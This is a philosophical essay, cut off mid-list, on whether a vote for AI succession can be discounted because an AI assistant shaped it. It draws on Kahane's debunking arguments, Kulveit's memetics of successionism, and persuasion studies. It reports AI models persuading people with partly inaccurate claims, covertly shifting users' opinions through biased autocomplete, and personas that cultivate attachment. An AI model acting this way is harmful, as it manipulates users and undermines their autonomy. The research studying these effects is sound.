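# Can consent to AI succession be discounted because AI or its designers produced it?

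## AI succession, consent and arguments from origin

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems, or the permanent transfer to them of control over the future. Most people recoil from the prospect. A minority of engineers, writers and investors are pro-succession, meaning they believe it would be good or at least acceptable, or simply want it to happen. One way to dismiss their view is to say that AI systems or their designers planted it. Philosophers have long debated dismissals of this kind, often in connection with religion and morality, and a common reply is that every belief and wish has an origin.

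In a hypothetical case, a citizen with no opinion about AI succession spends most evenings for a year talking with an AI assistant about work, family, politics and the future of humanity. The country then holds a referendum on whether to hand the future to AI permanently, and the citizen votes yes. A neighbour says this vote should not count, because the idea came from the assistant or the company behind it. The citizen answers that the neighbour's wish to survive came from evolution, and nobody proposes to discount the no votes for that reason.

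The wish to survive here means people's wish that they, their descendants and humanity continue to exist. Neither the citizen nor the neighbour knows whether the assistant ever argued for succession outright, whether its makers hoped for the result, or whether the citizen would have voted the same way after a year of reading library books. The neighbour's complaint depends heavily on such facts, but the citizen intends the reply to work whatever they turn out to be.

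### What the ballot would give away

Someone who votes for AI succession could be accepting either human extinction or the loss of human control over the future. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) separates these positions in *Handing over humanity*, an essay about the people she met on moving to San Francisco. Some people welcome the end of the species. Teslo cites the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as "an intermediary step" and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Others want humanity to survive but would entrust its direction to AI, a position called "handoverism". Teslo's main example is the writer Scott Alexander, whom she reads, with some hesitation, as favouring building a godlike AI, making sure that it is aligned (that its aims are the ones people meant it to have), and then asking it to arrange the world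 as it sees fit.

Each loss can occur without the other. If a handover went well, people might live long and comfortable lives in a civilisation they no longer direct. Conversely, a generation that kept full control to the end might choose to have no children and leave the planet to its machines.

Some writers extend the word "human" to any descendants of comparable moral standing, biological or not, so a world of conscious machines could count as humanity continuing. The neighbour is worried about the biological species, and "humanity" means that species throughout.

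A transfer of control to AI is succession, rather than delegation, when nobody can reverse it. A town that lets software run its traffic lights has only delegated control, because it can take the lights back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew a similar distinction in November 2026 between AI "running the world" and AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

The neighbour's reasons for opposing the two losses also differ. The wish to survive is a reason to vote against extinction, but a much weaker reason to vote against a comfortable handover, which everybody might survive. A neighbour who opposes the handover has some other motive, perhaps the wish to live under rules that people make for themselves, and the citizen would need to explain separately where that wish came from.

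### Who has defended succession

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its family imagery. *Mind Children* (1988) is named after his term for future intelligent machines, which he regarded as humanity's descendants. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that people should give these descendants every advantage and step aside once people could no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), argued the case at more length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or consensus gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession,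 either to AI or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable.

This is a forecast, and a person could accept every step of it with dread. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to know which of many possible successions was coming. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the change. He thinks that the universe is passing from an age of things that replicate to an age of things that someone designs, and that people should be proud of their part in it. He also thinks that humanity's record is poor, and that people can choose whether to see AIs as "our offspring" or as strangers. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), the abstract of a talk he gave in February 2026, describes AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, to be embraced "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*,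 he also contended that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, popularised the phrase "worthy successor". In the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel described a symposium he held under that name at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella invited his audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch now carrying it, perhaps not the best one available. Caring only for the species as it is would, he said, "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". His approval of succession is conditional, and his interview with the journalist Robert Wright (2026) covered, among other topics, two traits of a worthy successor and the succession scenarios to avoid.

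Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is on the list mainly because of a reported quarrel with Elon Musk. According to Vox, Page accused Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species, because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over.

It is hard to say how many people agree with them. Vox described the idea as "not a fringe view" and reported that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the machines had been trained on human writing. But the event was invitation-only, for people interested in the idea, and Faggella told a dissenting speaker that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. Vox also counted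 investors who have aligned themselves with effective accelerationism, a movement whose founder, Guillaume Verdon, professes no particular allegiance to biological life. This evidence is weaker, because a slogan in a social media profile does little to show that its owner wants humanity replaced.

Half a year later, Teslo, who belonged to the same community, thought that welcoming extinction was not a common position. By late 2026, however, AI companies were publicly disputing whether humans should hand authority to AI. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety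 circles". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly opposed the idea.

Amodei rejected the account of his own views the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public, but added that almost every plan he knew of for building superintelligence ended in a handover or something worse, whatever the planners preferred. So few people publicly support succession, a larger, uncounted group expect a handover, and many deny wanting one even though their work may lead to it.

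### Believing, wanting and consenting

The case of the citizen requires distinguishing between expecting something, approving of it and agreeing to it, which are easily confused. A patient facing surgery may believe that the operation is the best course, a belief that is true or false and that evidence can count for or against. She may still not want the operation, since many people dread what they believe is good for them. Signing the form is a separate act of consent, by which she gives up a claim and so permits what would otherwise wrong her. The surgeon must wait until she signs, however much she wants the operation, and may proceed once she has, even if she dreads it.

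People can also expect AI succession without wanting it or consenting to it. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other. Nothing he said gave anyone permission for it. Ball made a similar remark about the people who expect a handover: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Sutton expects succession and welcomes it, yet he told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if succession is inevitable, a refusal will not prevent it, and it is unclear what difference anyone's agreement could make.

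Consent also does not settle whether the outcome is good. Suppose an AI persuaded everybody, by honest argument and without pressure, to have no more children. Some philosophers hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way to it, and they would find nothing bad here. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", however freely people chose it.

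A citizen who consents to succession by voting for it can give up only their own claims, not their neighbour's. If the referendum binds the neighbour, it does so through the authority of a fair vote rather than the neighbour's consent. Teslo raises the same difficulty on a larger scale when she asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in.

### What an origin can spoil

The neighbour's complaint is a different argument depending on its target. When aimed at the citizen's belief that succession would be good, it is a debunking argument, one that gives a belief less weight because of how it came about. Such arguments can be accused of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source instead of its merits. For example, a friend might dismiss a man's recommendation of his dentist on the grounds that he only goes there because his mother sent him. That may be true, but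 it doesn't make the dentist's work any worse.

Still, a belief's origin sometimes matters to whether we should hold it. Someone reads forty degrees off a thermometer, concludes that the room is dangerously hot, and then notices that the thermometer hangs beside the oven. She commits no fallacy if she ignores the reading from then on. She has lost her reason for thinking the room is hot, though it would be a mistake to infer that it is cool. Similarly, a sensible neighbour would claim only that the citizen's year of conversation is no evidence for succession, and would leave open whether succession is good.

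Evidence matters much less if the target is the citizen's preference, since a preference is not obviously the sort of thing that can be true or false. The natural objection is that the preference is not really the citizen's own. The citizen would then lack autonomy, which means governing one's life by motives that are one's own. Two medical students might want equally badly to be doctors, one because of a love of the subject that began at school and the other because her father has told her since she was four that she will be one. Some people judge whether the second student's wish is her own only by how well it fits the rest of her present outlook, while others want to know how she got it. The same disagreement arises over the citizen's wish, with the assistant in the father's place.

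Consent differs from belief and preference because its validity depends partly on how it was obtained. A signature given at gunpoint is not valid consent, and pointing out the gun is not a genetic fallacy. The same is true of consent to surgery if the surgeon lied about the risks. Patel touched on this when he said that before backing a revolution he would want to know what kind of change he was "signing on the dotted line" for. So even if the neighbour can't show that the citizen's belief is baseless or that the preference is alien to the citizen, the neighbour could still have a case against the act of voting yes.

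The separation affects the citizen's reply as much as the complaint. Evolution may have given the neighbour a preference for survival, and perhaps beliefs to go with it. But the neighbour has not consented to anything, so there is no consent for an evolutionary explanation to undermine. Whether a refusal needs an acceptable origin is a separate question, and the citizen cannot assume the answer.

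### The citizen's retort

The citizen's reply is the standard objection that an argument proves too much. An argument proves too much if, were it sound, it would also establish something its author rejects. Suppose a father tells his daughter that she does not need a telephone because people lived without one for thousands of years. She can reply that they also lived without antibiotics, which he has no intention of giving up. Her reply shows that his argument, as it stands, cannot justify his refusal. It does not show which step is faulty or that she needs a telephone.

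The citizen's reply applies just as broadly and has the same limits. If having an outside cause is enough to discount a preference, then the wish to survive must be discounted along with the wish for succession. The reply doesn't show whether succession is a good idea. The neighbour can look for another argument against succession or accept that both wishes should be discounted, though few people would do so gladly.

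More often the neighbour will insist that a year with a commercial product is different from four billion years of natural selection. The citizen will then suspect special pleading, which means exempting one's own case from a rule without a reason that is independent of the case. A motorist does this if he wants speeding fines for everyone but thinks his own is unfair because he was in a hurry, since other drivers are in a hurry too. An ambulance driver who asks for the same exemption has a reason that would hold for anybody carrying a patient, and benefiting from it herself doesn't weaken that reason.

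## The debunking argument, premise by premise

Whether the neighbour is guilty of special pleading depends on what rule the neighbour is applying, and "the idea came from the assistant" is not yet a rule. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, supplied one. He was writing about natural selection and morality, but he thought that the evolutionary arguments were instances of a pattern people apply to beliefs of every kind. The pattern has two premises and a conclusion, where *p* stands for any claim and X for any process:

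- Causal premise: X explains a person's belief that *p*.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that *p* is unjustified.

An off-track process produces a belief whether or not the belief is true. Kahane's simplest example is someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe. Most off-track processes are less random and push steadily in one direction. A doting mother, for example, admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. The neighbour suspects that the assistant likewise would have persuaded the citizen to accept succession whatever succession would be like.

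The debunking argument depends mainly on its epistemic premise. Every belief has some causal explanation, so the causal premise alone doesn't undermine any belief. This makes the citizen's retort harder to defend, because the citizen must claim both that evolution caused the neighbour's belief that humanity ought to survive and that evolution is off-track about such things.

### Unjustified but not false

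Someone who learns that an off-track process produced her belief acquires what philosophers call an undermining defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without being evidence against it. The fact that the thermometer was beside an oven is one example. Daniel Korman's *Debunking arguments* (2019) describes a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, and then learns that the author wrote it as fiction. A photograph showing the planet to be bare rock would instead be evidence against the story itself.

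Korman adds that a debunker need not claim the belief was never justified. The reader was reasonable until someone told her about the author. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's belief is justified while she is unaware of an off-track influence on it, but Kahane thinks that on any plausible view she cannot justifiably keep the belief once she knows. So the citizen may have been entitled to think well of succession until the neighbour spoke up.

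Debunking the citizen's belief would also do little to support the neighbour's opposite belief, which Kahane says would at most become somewhat more credible by comparison. Debunking arguments can even undermine both sides of a dispute at once, which would leave neither the citizen nor the neighbour with an opinion they could defend.

### What the causal premise has to exclude

Kahane uses an example about Karl Marx to show how demanding the causal premise is. Marx suffered from *hidradenitis suppurativa*, an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and someone suggested that this was the source of his views on alienation (roughly, the estrangement of workers from their work and from themselves). Kahane thinks it would be absurd to treat even a correct diagnosis as casting doubt on Marx's claims. Anyone who wants to reject those claims has to find flaws in the reasons Marx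 gave.

This still leaves room for some debunking arguments. But the full explanation of any belief includes factors that have nothing to do with truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, and nobody doubts the theory for that reason. A debunker therefore has to show that an off-track factor's role left no room for any process that would have tracked the truth.

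Marx's belief could survive the debunking argument in two ways. The disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have produced the belief but then led him to look for reasons, and he found good ones that sustained the belief from then on. Kahane calls this second case post hoc justification. He distinguishes it from post hoc rationalisation, where the off-track influence also governs the search for reasons, so the person accepts whatever seems to help. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because in both cases the conviction came before the arguments.

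The citizen could use both escapes. Suppose the assistant first mentioned succession in March, the citizen was intrigued, and by September the citizen had read Moravec, Sutton and several of their critics. If that reading now sustains the belief, the causal premise is false, even though the citizen would never have opened the books without the assistant. But the neighbour might ask who drew up the reading list. If the assistant chose and summarised the books, and made the critics sound dull, then the later reasons also came through the assistant and do not help the citizen much.

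Kahane argues that a belief's origin matters even if a rationaliser has hit on good arguments for it, because whether a belief *is* justified is a different question from whether it *could be*. Examining those arguments addresses only the second question. A man who believes a theorem because his horoscope told him to is not justified by a proof he has never read. Besides, people eventually have no further reasons to give, and in questions of value this tends to happen early. They support one value judgement with another until they reach an intuition, something that simply seems right to them. A debunking explanation of that intuition can take away the only support there was.

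So some pro-succession views are more vulnerable to debunking than others. Sutton's forecast consists of claims about governments, researchers, intelligence and power, and a critic can examine each without knowing anything about Sutton. Faggella's image of consciousness as a flame, with humanity as its present torch, is more like an intuition. If someone could show that people find the image compelling only because of some off-track influence, there might be little other reason to accept it.

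### Kulveit's explanation of why the view spreads

The fullest attempt to explain pro-succession views in this spirit is *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit. He uses "successionism" for ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Memetics is the study of ideas as things that get copied from mind to mind and that, like genes, can spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit says at the outset that he will ask why these ideologies spread and leave aside whether they are true.

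Kulveit's mechanism starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Some ideas spread because they help with this, such as the idea that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. But errors also arise when two of a person's own models of the world conflict, which is how he understands cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that do not fit together. An idea that removes the conflict brings relief, so people are inclined to keep it and repeat it. If many people have the same conflict, an idea that resolves it can spread widely.

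Nobody has to design such an idea. People recombine old thoughts and say the results aloud. Most go nowhere, but a few catch on. Kulveit compares this to an algorithm searching the space of possible ideas. The ideas that catch on fit the discomfort, and they would fit it equally well if they were false.

He lists five tensions that he thinks AI has created. First, most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that minds far more powerful than ours would be hard to control and unlikely to share our values, yet they keep speeding up the work, and hardly anyone is willing to see themselves as a villain. Second, people are sad about becoming obsolete, since machines may overtake them at the things they are proud of. Third, dread of an existential catastrophe makes the subject hard to think about at all. Fourth, people like to be on the winning side and feel pressure to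 embrace whatever looks inevitable. Fifth, people have learned from a few centuries of experience that technology makes life better, which clashes with the warnings about AI.

People who held an ideology that relieved all of this would believe that their work on AI makes them heroes, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Belief in succession fits this description well, because a builder who accepts it becomes something like a proud parent. Kulveit thinks its ingredients already existed. They include disgust at human cruelty, guilt about the environment, the campaigns that widened moral concern beyond one's own race or species, Moravec's image of machines as children, the belief that history has a direction, and an admiration for strength that he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists.

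Ideas other than succession would also relieve the tensions. Kulveit mentions that people can tell themselves it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI, that one has to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't very high. He describes successionism as a less common but unsurprising outcome. The tensions may explain why a person at an AI company wants some comforting story, but they do much less to explain why that person settled on succession when easier stories were available.

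### The part that AI systems play

Kulveit thinks AI adds something new because ideas can now spread through language models as well as through people. He describes two pressures on the personas that these models adopt. In unmoderated settings, the personas that last are the ones that get people to spend time and resources on them. These personas claim to be conscious, form one-sided attachments with users, and promote grand theories of history and of partnership between humans and AI. Companies that sell AI systems instead need their assistants to appear harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious.

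Typical assistants of 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell in between on his account. Their answers treated succession as possible in theory but emphasized protecting humans. He concludes that AI systems spread successionist ideas, mostly in softer forms such as talk of partnership, "cosmic evolution" or the moral standing of machines. He calls the overall effect unclear, though he expects ideas to gain an advantage when they match the systems' usual output.

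This helps the neighbour less than one might expect. The citizen's assistant is a commercial product, so the pressure on it is mostly against promoting succession outright. If Kulveit is right, the citizen probably heard a lot from it about partnership and machine consciousness over the year, then took the last step, to favouring succession, without its help. But then the citizen's own reasoning is part of the explanation, and to defend the causal premise, the neighbour has to show that this reasoning made no difference. It would also take experiments to find out how far such conversations shift people's opinions, and Kulveit describes selection pressures but doesn't measure their effect on users.

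### Kulveit's case in Kahane's form

Kulveit did not set his argument out in premises. In Kahane's form it would go roughly as follows:

- Causal premise: relief from the five tensions explains why people believe that succession would be good.
- Epistemic premise: an idea that brings this relief will spread whether or not it is true.
- Conclusion: these people's belief that succession would be good is unjustified.

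Kulveit never states this conclusion. He says he believes successionist ideologies are "both false and dangerous", but their falsity could not follow from the premises even if both were secure. To argue that they are false, he relies on a short appendix of counterarguments, some of them about whether anyone would have the right to make such a decision. His practical advice is closer to what the premises can support, and its aim is roughly what an undermining defeater should achieve. He hopes that knowing about the process will act as a "weak antibody", so that people who meet an elegant answer to their worries about AI, especially one in which they are the hero, will stop and think.

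Kulveit gives decent support to the epistemic premise. Whether an idea relieves a tension depends on how it fits with a person's other attitudes, and a false idea can fit well. But the premise holds only insofar as ideas spread by relieving tension. Kulveit says that ideas also spread because they make good predictions or improve people's lives, so cultural evolution as a whole is not off-track. He also calls the rule that technology leads to prosperity broadly successful. Someone who thinks well of AI succession because earlier technologies turned out well is generalising from evidence, though perhaps far too boldly.

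So the argument depends on the causal premise to separate relief from everything else, and here Kulveit assumes a great deal. He offers a mechanism, a plausible list of tensions and quotations showing that suitable ideas are in circulation. These make it likely that some people would adopt such ideas, but they don't show that relief explains any particular person's belief. He offers no survey or comparison between people who feel the tensions and people who don't. He writes that in his view the spread of these ideologies depends "more" on resolving dissonance than on being true or morally sound, but Kahane's causal premise requires a stronger claim.

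When a commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that most people who hold the view have reasoned their way to it, Kulveit added an argument. He replied that many ideas become popular because they help people predict observations, manipulate the physical world or coordinate with others, but successionist ideas do not. He added that the ideas that make up successionism, especially misanthropy, do not seem attractive enough to explain its spread. He also said that questions about the nature of value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that nearly no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind. He guessed that rigorous reasoning accounts for some of the spread, but not a large part.

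This argument by elimination has some force. If a view has weak arguments and enthusiastic supporters, it is natural to wonder what else attracts them. But honest people often reason badly about hard subjects, and a bad argument can be what convinced them. Their belief would then be unjustified because of the argument rather than the five tensions.

Other commenters challenged the causal premise. One thought Kulveit was assuming that successionists' minds work like his own. This commenter believed that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness that the idea is supposed to relieve, because their faith in progress stops them from seriously considering the downsides. Another, who defended succession, pointed out that they did not work in AI and so lacked the temptations Kulveit described. They argued that if humanity has many ways to destroy itself, people will find one before long,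 with or without AI. In their view, a powerful AI would be much better at preserving itself than we are, so building it gives intelligence in the solar system a chance of surviving, whereas stopping probably leaves nothing at all.

The disclaimer about not working in AI does less than its author hoped, because only the builders' tension is limited to people in the field, and anyone can dread a catastrophe. The argument about risk is a bigger problem for Kulveit. Its premises may well be wrong, but people can dispute them, and someone who holds the view because of them does not fit the causal premise.

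A weaker claim survives these objections. A curator of LessWrong, recommending the post, said that calling an idea "memetically fit" was mainly a reminder that its popularity is not necessarily good evidence that it is correct. That seems right, and it doesn't require explaining why any individual believes the idea. If comforting ideas about AI would spread through AI companies whether or not they were true, then the number of clever people there who accept succession is very weak evidence about whether it would be good.

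### Explaining opponents before answering them

The sharpest criticism of the post came from Richard Ngo, who used to research AI alignment and governance at OpenAI and DeepMind. He agreed that memetic forces are powerful and underrated, but thought it bad form to "psychologize" one's political opponents before responding to their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts, with the first describing how ideologies spread in terms neutral enough for both sides to accept, the second arguing against successionism, and only then a third explaining its appeal. He added that someone could write a similar post about the AI safety movement, and suggested that Kulveit's was a new weapon in a long quarrel between that movement and people who want to accelerate AI.

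Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideology of AI doom, and notes on it, but that others had already covered it well for the same readers. He said he used a case study because readers tend not to see the point of an abstract account without one. He thought any single example would have been controversial, because explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, whatever the ideology. He agreed that he could have used several examples and called this valid criticism. Other readers saw nothing to apologise for. One wrote that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace the human race are a danger to it, and praised the post for showing how a person ends up among them.

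Ngo presented discussing a view's arguments before its psychological causes as a matter of good form, but Kahane's causal premise gives a better reason for that order. A debunker has to show that good reasons played no part in sustaining a belief, which seems hard to do without first examining those reasons. A critic who has examined Sutton's case and found it weak can fairly ask why an able scientist remains attached to it, but starting with the scientist's discomfort assumes that good reasons played no part.

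The complaint is weaker where a view rests on intuition alone, since there may be no arguments to answer first. The textbook objection to attacking the speaker is that who is speaking has no bearing on whether the claim is true, although one of the puzzles in Scott Aikin's *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (2025) is that who is speaking sometimes does seem relevant. A debunking argument avoids the textbook objection if it is used only to question whether the believer is entitled to the belief. Kulveit goes further by using the word "false" in the main text, and he gives his reasons for it in an appendix.

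### Belief, preference and consent

The neighbour claims that the citizen's belief is unjustified, and also wants the vote not to count. It helps to write the argument out separately for the citizen's beliefs, desires and vote.

The version about belief goes:

1. A year of conversation with the assistant explains the citizen's belief that succession would be good.
2. That year would have produced the belief whether or not succession would be good.
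3. So the citizen's belief is unjustified.

Both premises may be false, but they make sense, and together they support the conclusion. However, the second premise treats the goodness of succession as a fact that the citizen could miss. This presupposes objectivism, the theory that what is good does not depend on anybody's attitudes, and Kahane thinks debunkers in ethics usually overlook this. If value comes from our own deepest concerns, there is no independent truth for those concerns to track, so it makes no sense to complain that an off-track process produced them. The citizen's beliefs about plain facts, such as whether the AI would keep its promises or feel anything, are open to debunking on any theory of value.

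The version about preference runs into trouble halfway:

1. A year of conversation with the assistant explains why the citizen wants succession.
2. That year would have produced the wish whether or not...
3. So the citizen's wish deserves less weight.

There is no obvious way to finish the second line, because a wish is not true or false. Korman's examples of attitudes that debunkers target are beliefs, intuitions and experiences, all of which present the world as being a certain way. A woman who wants to live by the sea because she grew up there would have wanted mountains if she had grown up among them, but nobody concludes that her wish should carry less weight when she looks for a house. Kulveit made a related observation about the large crosses on Alpine summits in a later post, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. Biology explains why people like good food and comfortable temperatures,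 but it is hard to see why it would make anyone want a cross at three thousand metres. A villager who wants one there got the wish from a culture, and that does not make the wish an error.

The neighbour could complete the line with "whether or not succession is worth wanting". But this brings objectivism back in, and it makes the target the citizen's judgement that succession is worth wanting, which is a belief again. Debunking a belief can weaken a wish that depends on it. A man who wants a hair tonic because he thinks it cures baldness will usually stop wanting it when he learns that the seller made the claim up. But if he still wants the tonic because he likes the smell, the argument is no objection to that wish. The other way to complete the line is "whether or not the wish is really the citizen's own". That is a serious charge, but it isn't about tracking the truth, and it needs an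 account of what makes a wish one's own.

The version about consent has the opposite problem:

1. A year of conversation with the assistant explains why the citizen voted yes.
2. That year would have produced a yes vote whether or not succession would be good.
3. So the citizen's vote gives no valid consent.

The second line makes sense here, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A patient whose doctor has carefully explained two equally suitable treatments might toss a coin and sign the form for one of them. Kahane's coin-tosser had an unjustified belief, but this patient's consent is valid, and the surgeon may operate. Similarly, a voter who chooses a mayor by horoscope has a poor reason for the choice but casts a valid ballot. A threat or a lie, however, would be grounds for discounting the consent or the vote. To discount the citizen's vote, the neighbour therefore needs a premise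 about what the assistant or its makers did to get it. Kahane's schema contains no such premise. Kulveit comes nearest to one in a line of his appendix, where he says that the main paths to succession are "force or trickery".

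## How far AI changes what people think

Whether the neighbour attacks the citizen's belief, wish or vote, the argument starts from the claim that a year of conversation with the assistant explains it. Experiments can test part of this claim. Researchers have run large experiments on whether talking to an AI changes people's political opinions, though on issues such as healthcare and taxation rather than the future of humanity.

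### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told each model to argue for a particular position. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to that position on average than people who had no such conversation. Among participants contacted again a month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

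These points measure how strongly a person agrees, not how many people changed sides. Someone the AI moved by a typical nine points, from 20 to 29, would still vote no.

Much of the same team then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about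 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

Most of this persuasion had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. The researchers had announced the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up. Still, one would expect the effects to fade after a 15-minute conversation about a policy that people may not have thought about again.

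These experiments were short, whereas the citizen had hundreds of conversations with the assistant over a year. The experiments might therefore understate the assistant's influence, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect or make it grow. Or they might overstate it, because their AI had instructions to persuade and nobody has shown that the citizen's assistant did, and because the citizen's evening conversations were mostly about work and family.

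### Persuasion by information

Much of the effect in these experiments seems to have come from information. In the 2025 study, a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some subtler techniques, such as recasting a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the models in those tests had at most a participant's starting opinion, the reasons given for it and a few facts such as age and party. An assistant that had talked to someone for a year would have far more information.

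The 2026 study tested the role of information more directly by making the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters had. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had returned for extra coaching disappeared. Participants also rated the slower AI lower, mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less so on whether they felt understood.

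Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither tailored messages nor messages that drew people into an exchange were clearly better than a generic one. In the other 2025 experiments, however, a conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The two teams therefore disagree about whether conversation itself makes an AI more persuasive, but neither found that an AI succeeds by working out an individual's weak points.

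This is mostly good for citizens, because someone persuaded by facts can give reasons for their view. But only about 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, and for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to focus on information. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people were no more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Lying doesn't explain the AI's persuasiveness, though, since one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

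The models also argued for whatever position the researchers gave them, liberal or conservative. An assistant told to argue for succession would presumably be as fluent as one told to argue against it.

### Influence without an argument

AI may also influence people by helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

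Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published a larger study in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, some saw suggested phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, this group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

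That last finding does not rule out ordinary persuasion, since people who reject a suggestion have still read it. A better clue is that a third group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, was affected less than people who saw them phrase by phrase as they wrote, so something about the writing itself seems to have mattered. Williams-Ceci suggested that people may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the assistant's points come to mind more easily. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations and did not measure how long the effect lasted.

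A second experiment, with 1,097 people, used four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers told some about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

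Suspicion seems to protect people better when an AI argues with them openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to talk people out of a misconception about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Perhaps people can discount an argument once they distrust its source, but find this harder when the source is helping to write their own sentences. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

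An AI can also influence people without giving reasons. In one test described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an algorithm's answer with no explanation. They changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was trained for the task, so they had some reason to defer to it, but it was biased.

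If the citizen used the assistant to draft letters or posts about the future of humanity, some influence of this kind is plausible. The citizen might sincerely deny it, but most people in the writing experiments also denied being influenced, even though their opinions had shifted.

### What nobody has measured

A search for a poll asking whether AI should replace humanity, or take permanent control of its future, turned up none. The nearest polls are about related fears:

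- In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by a group that campaigns on the issue, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proven it safe.
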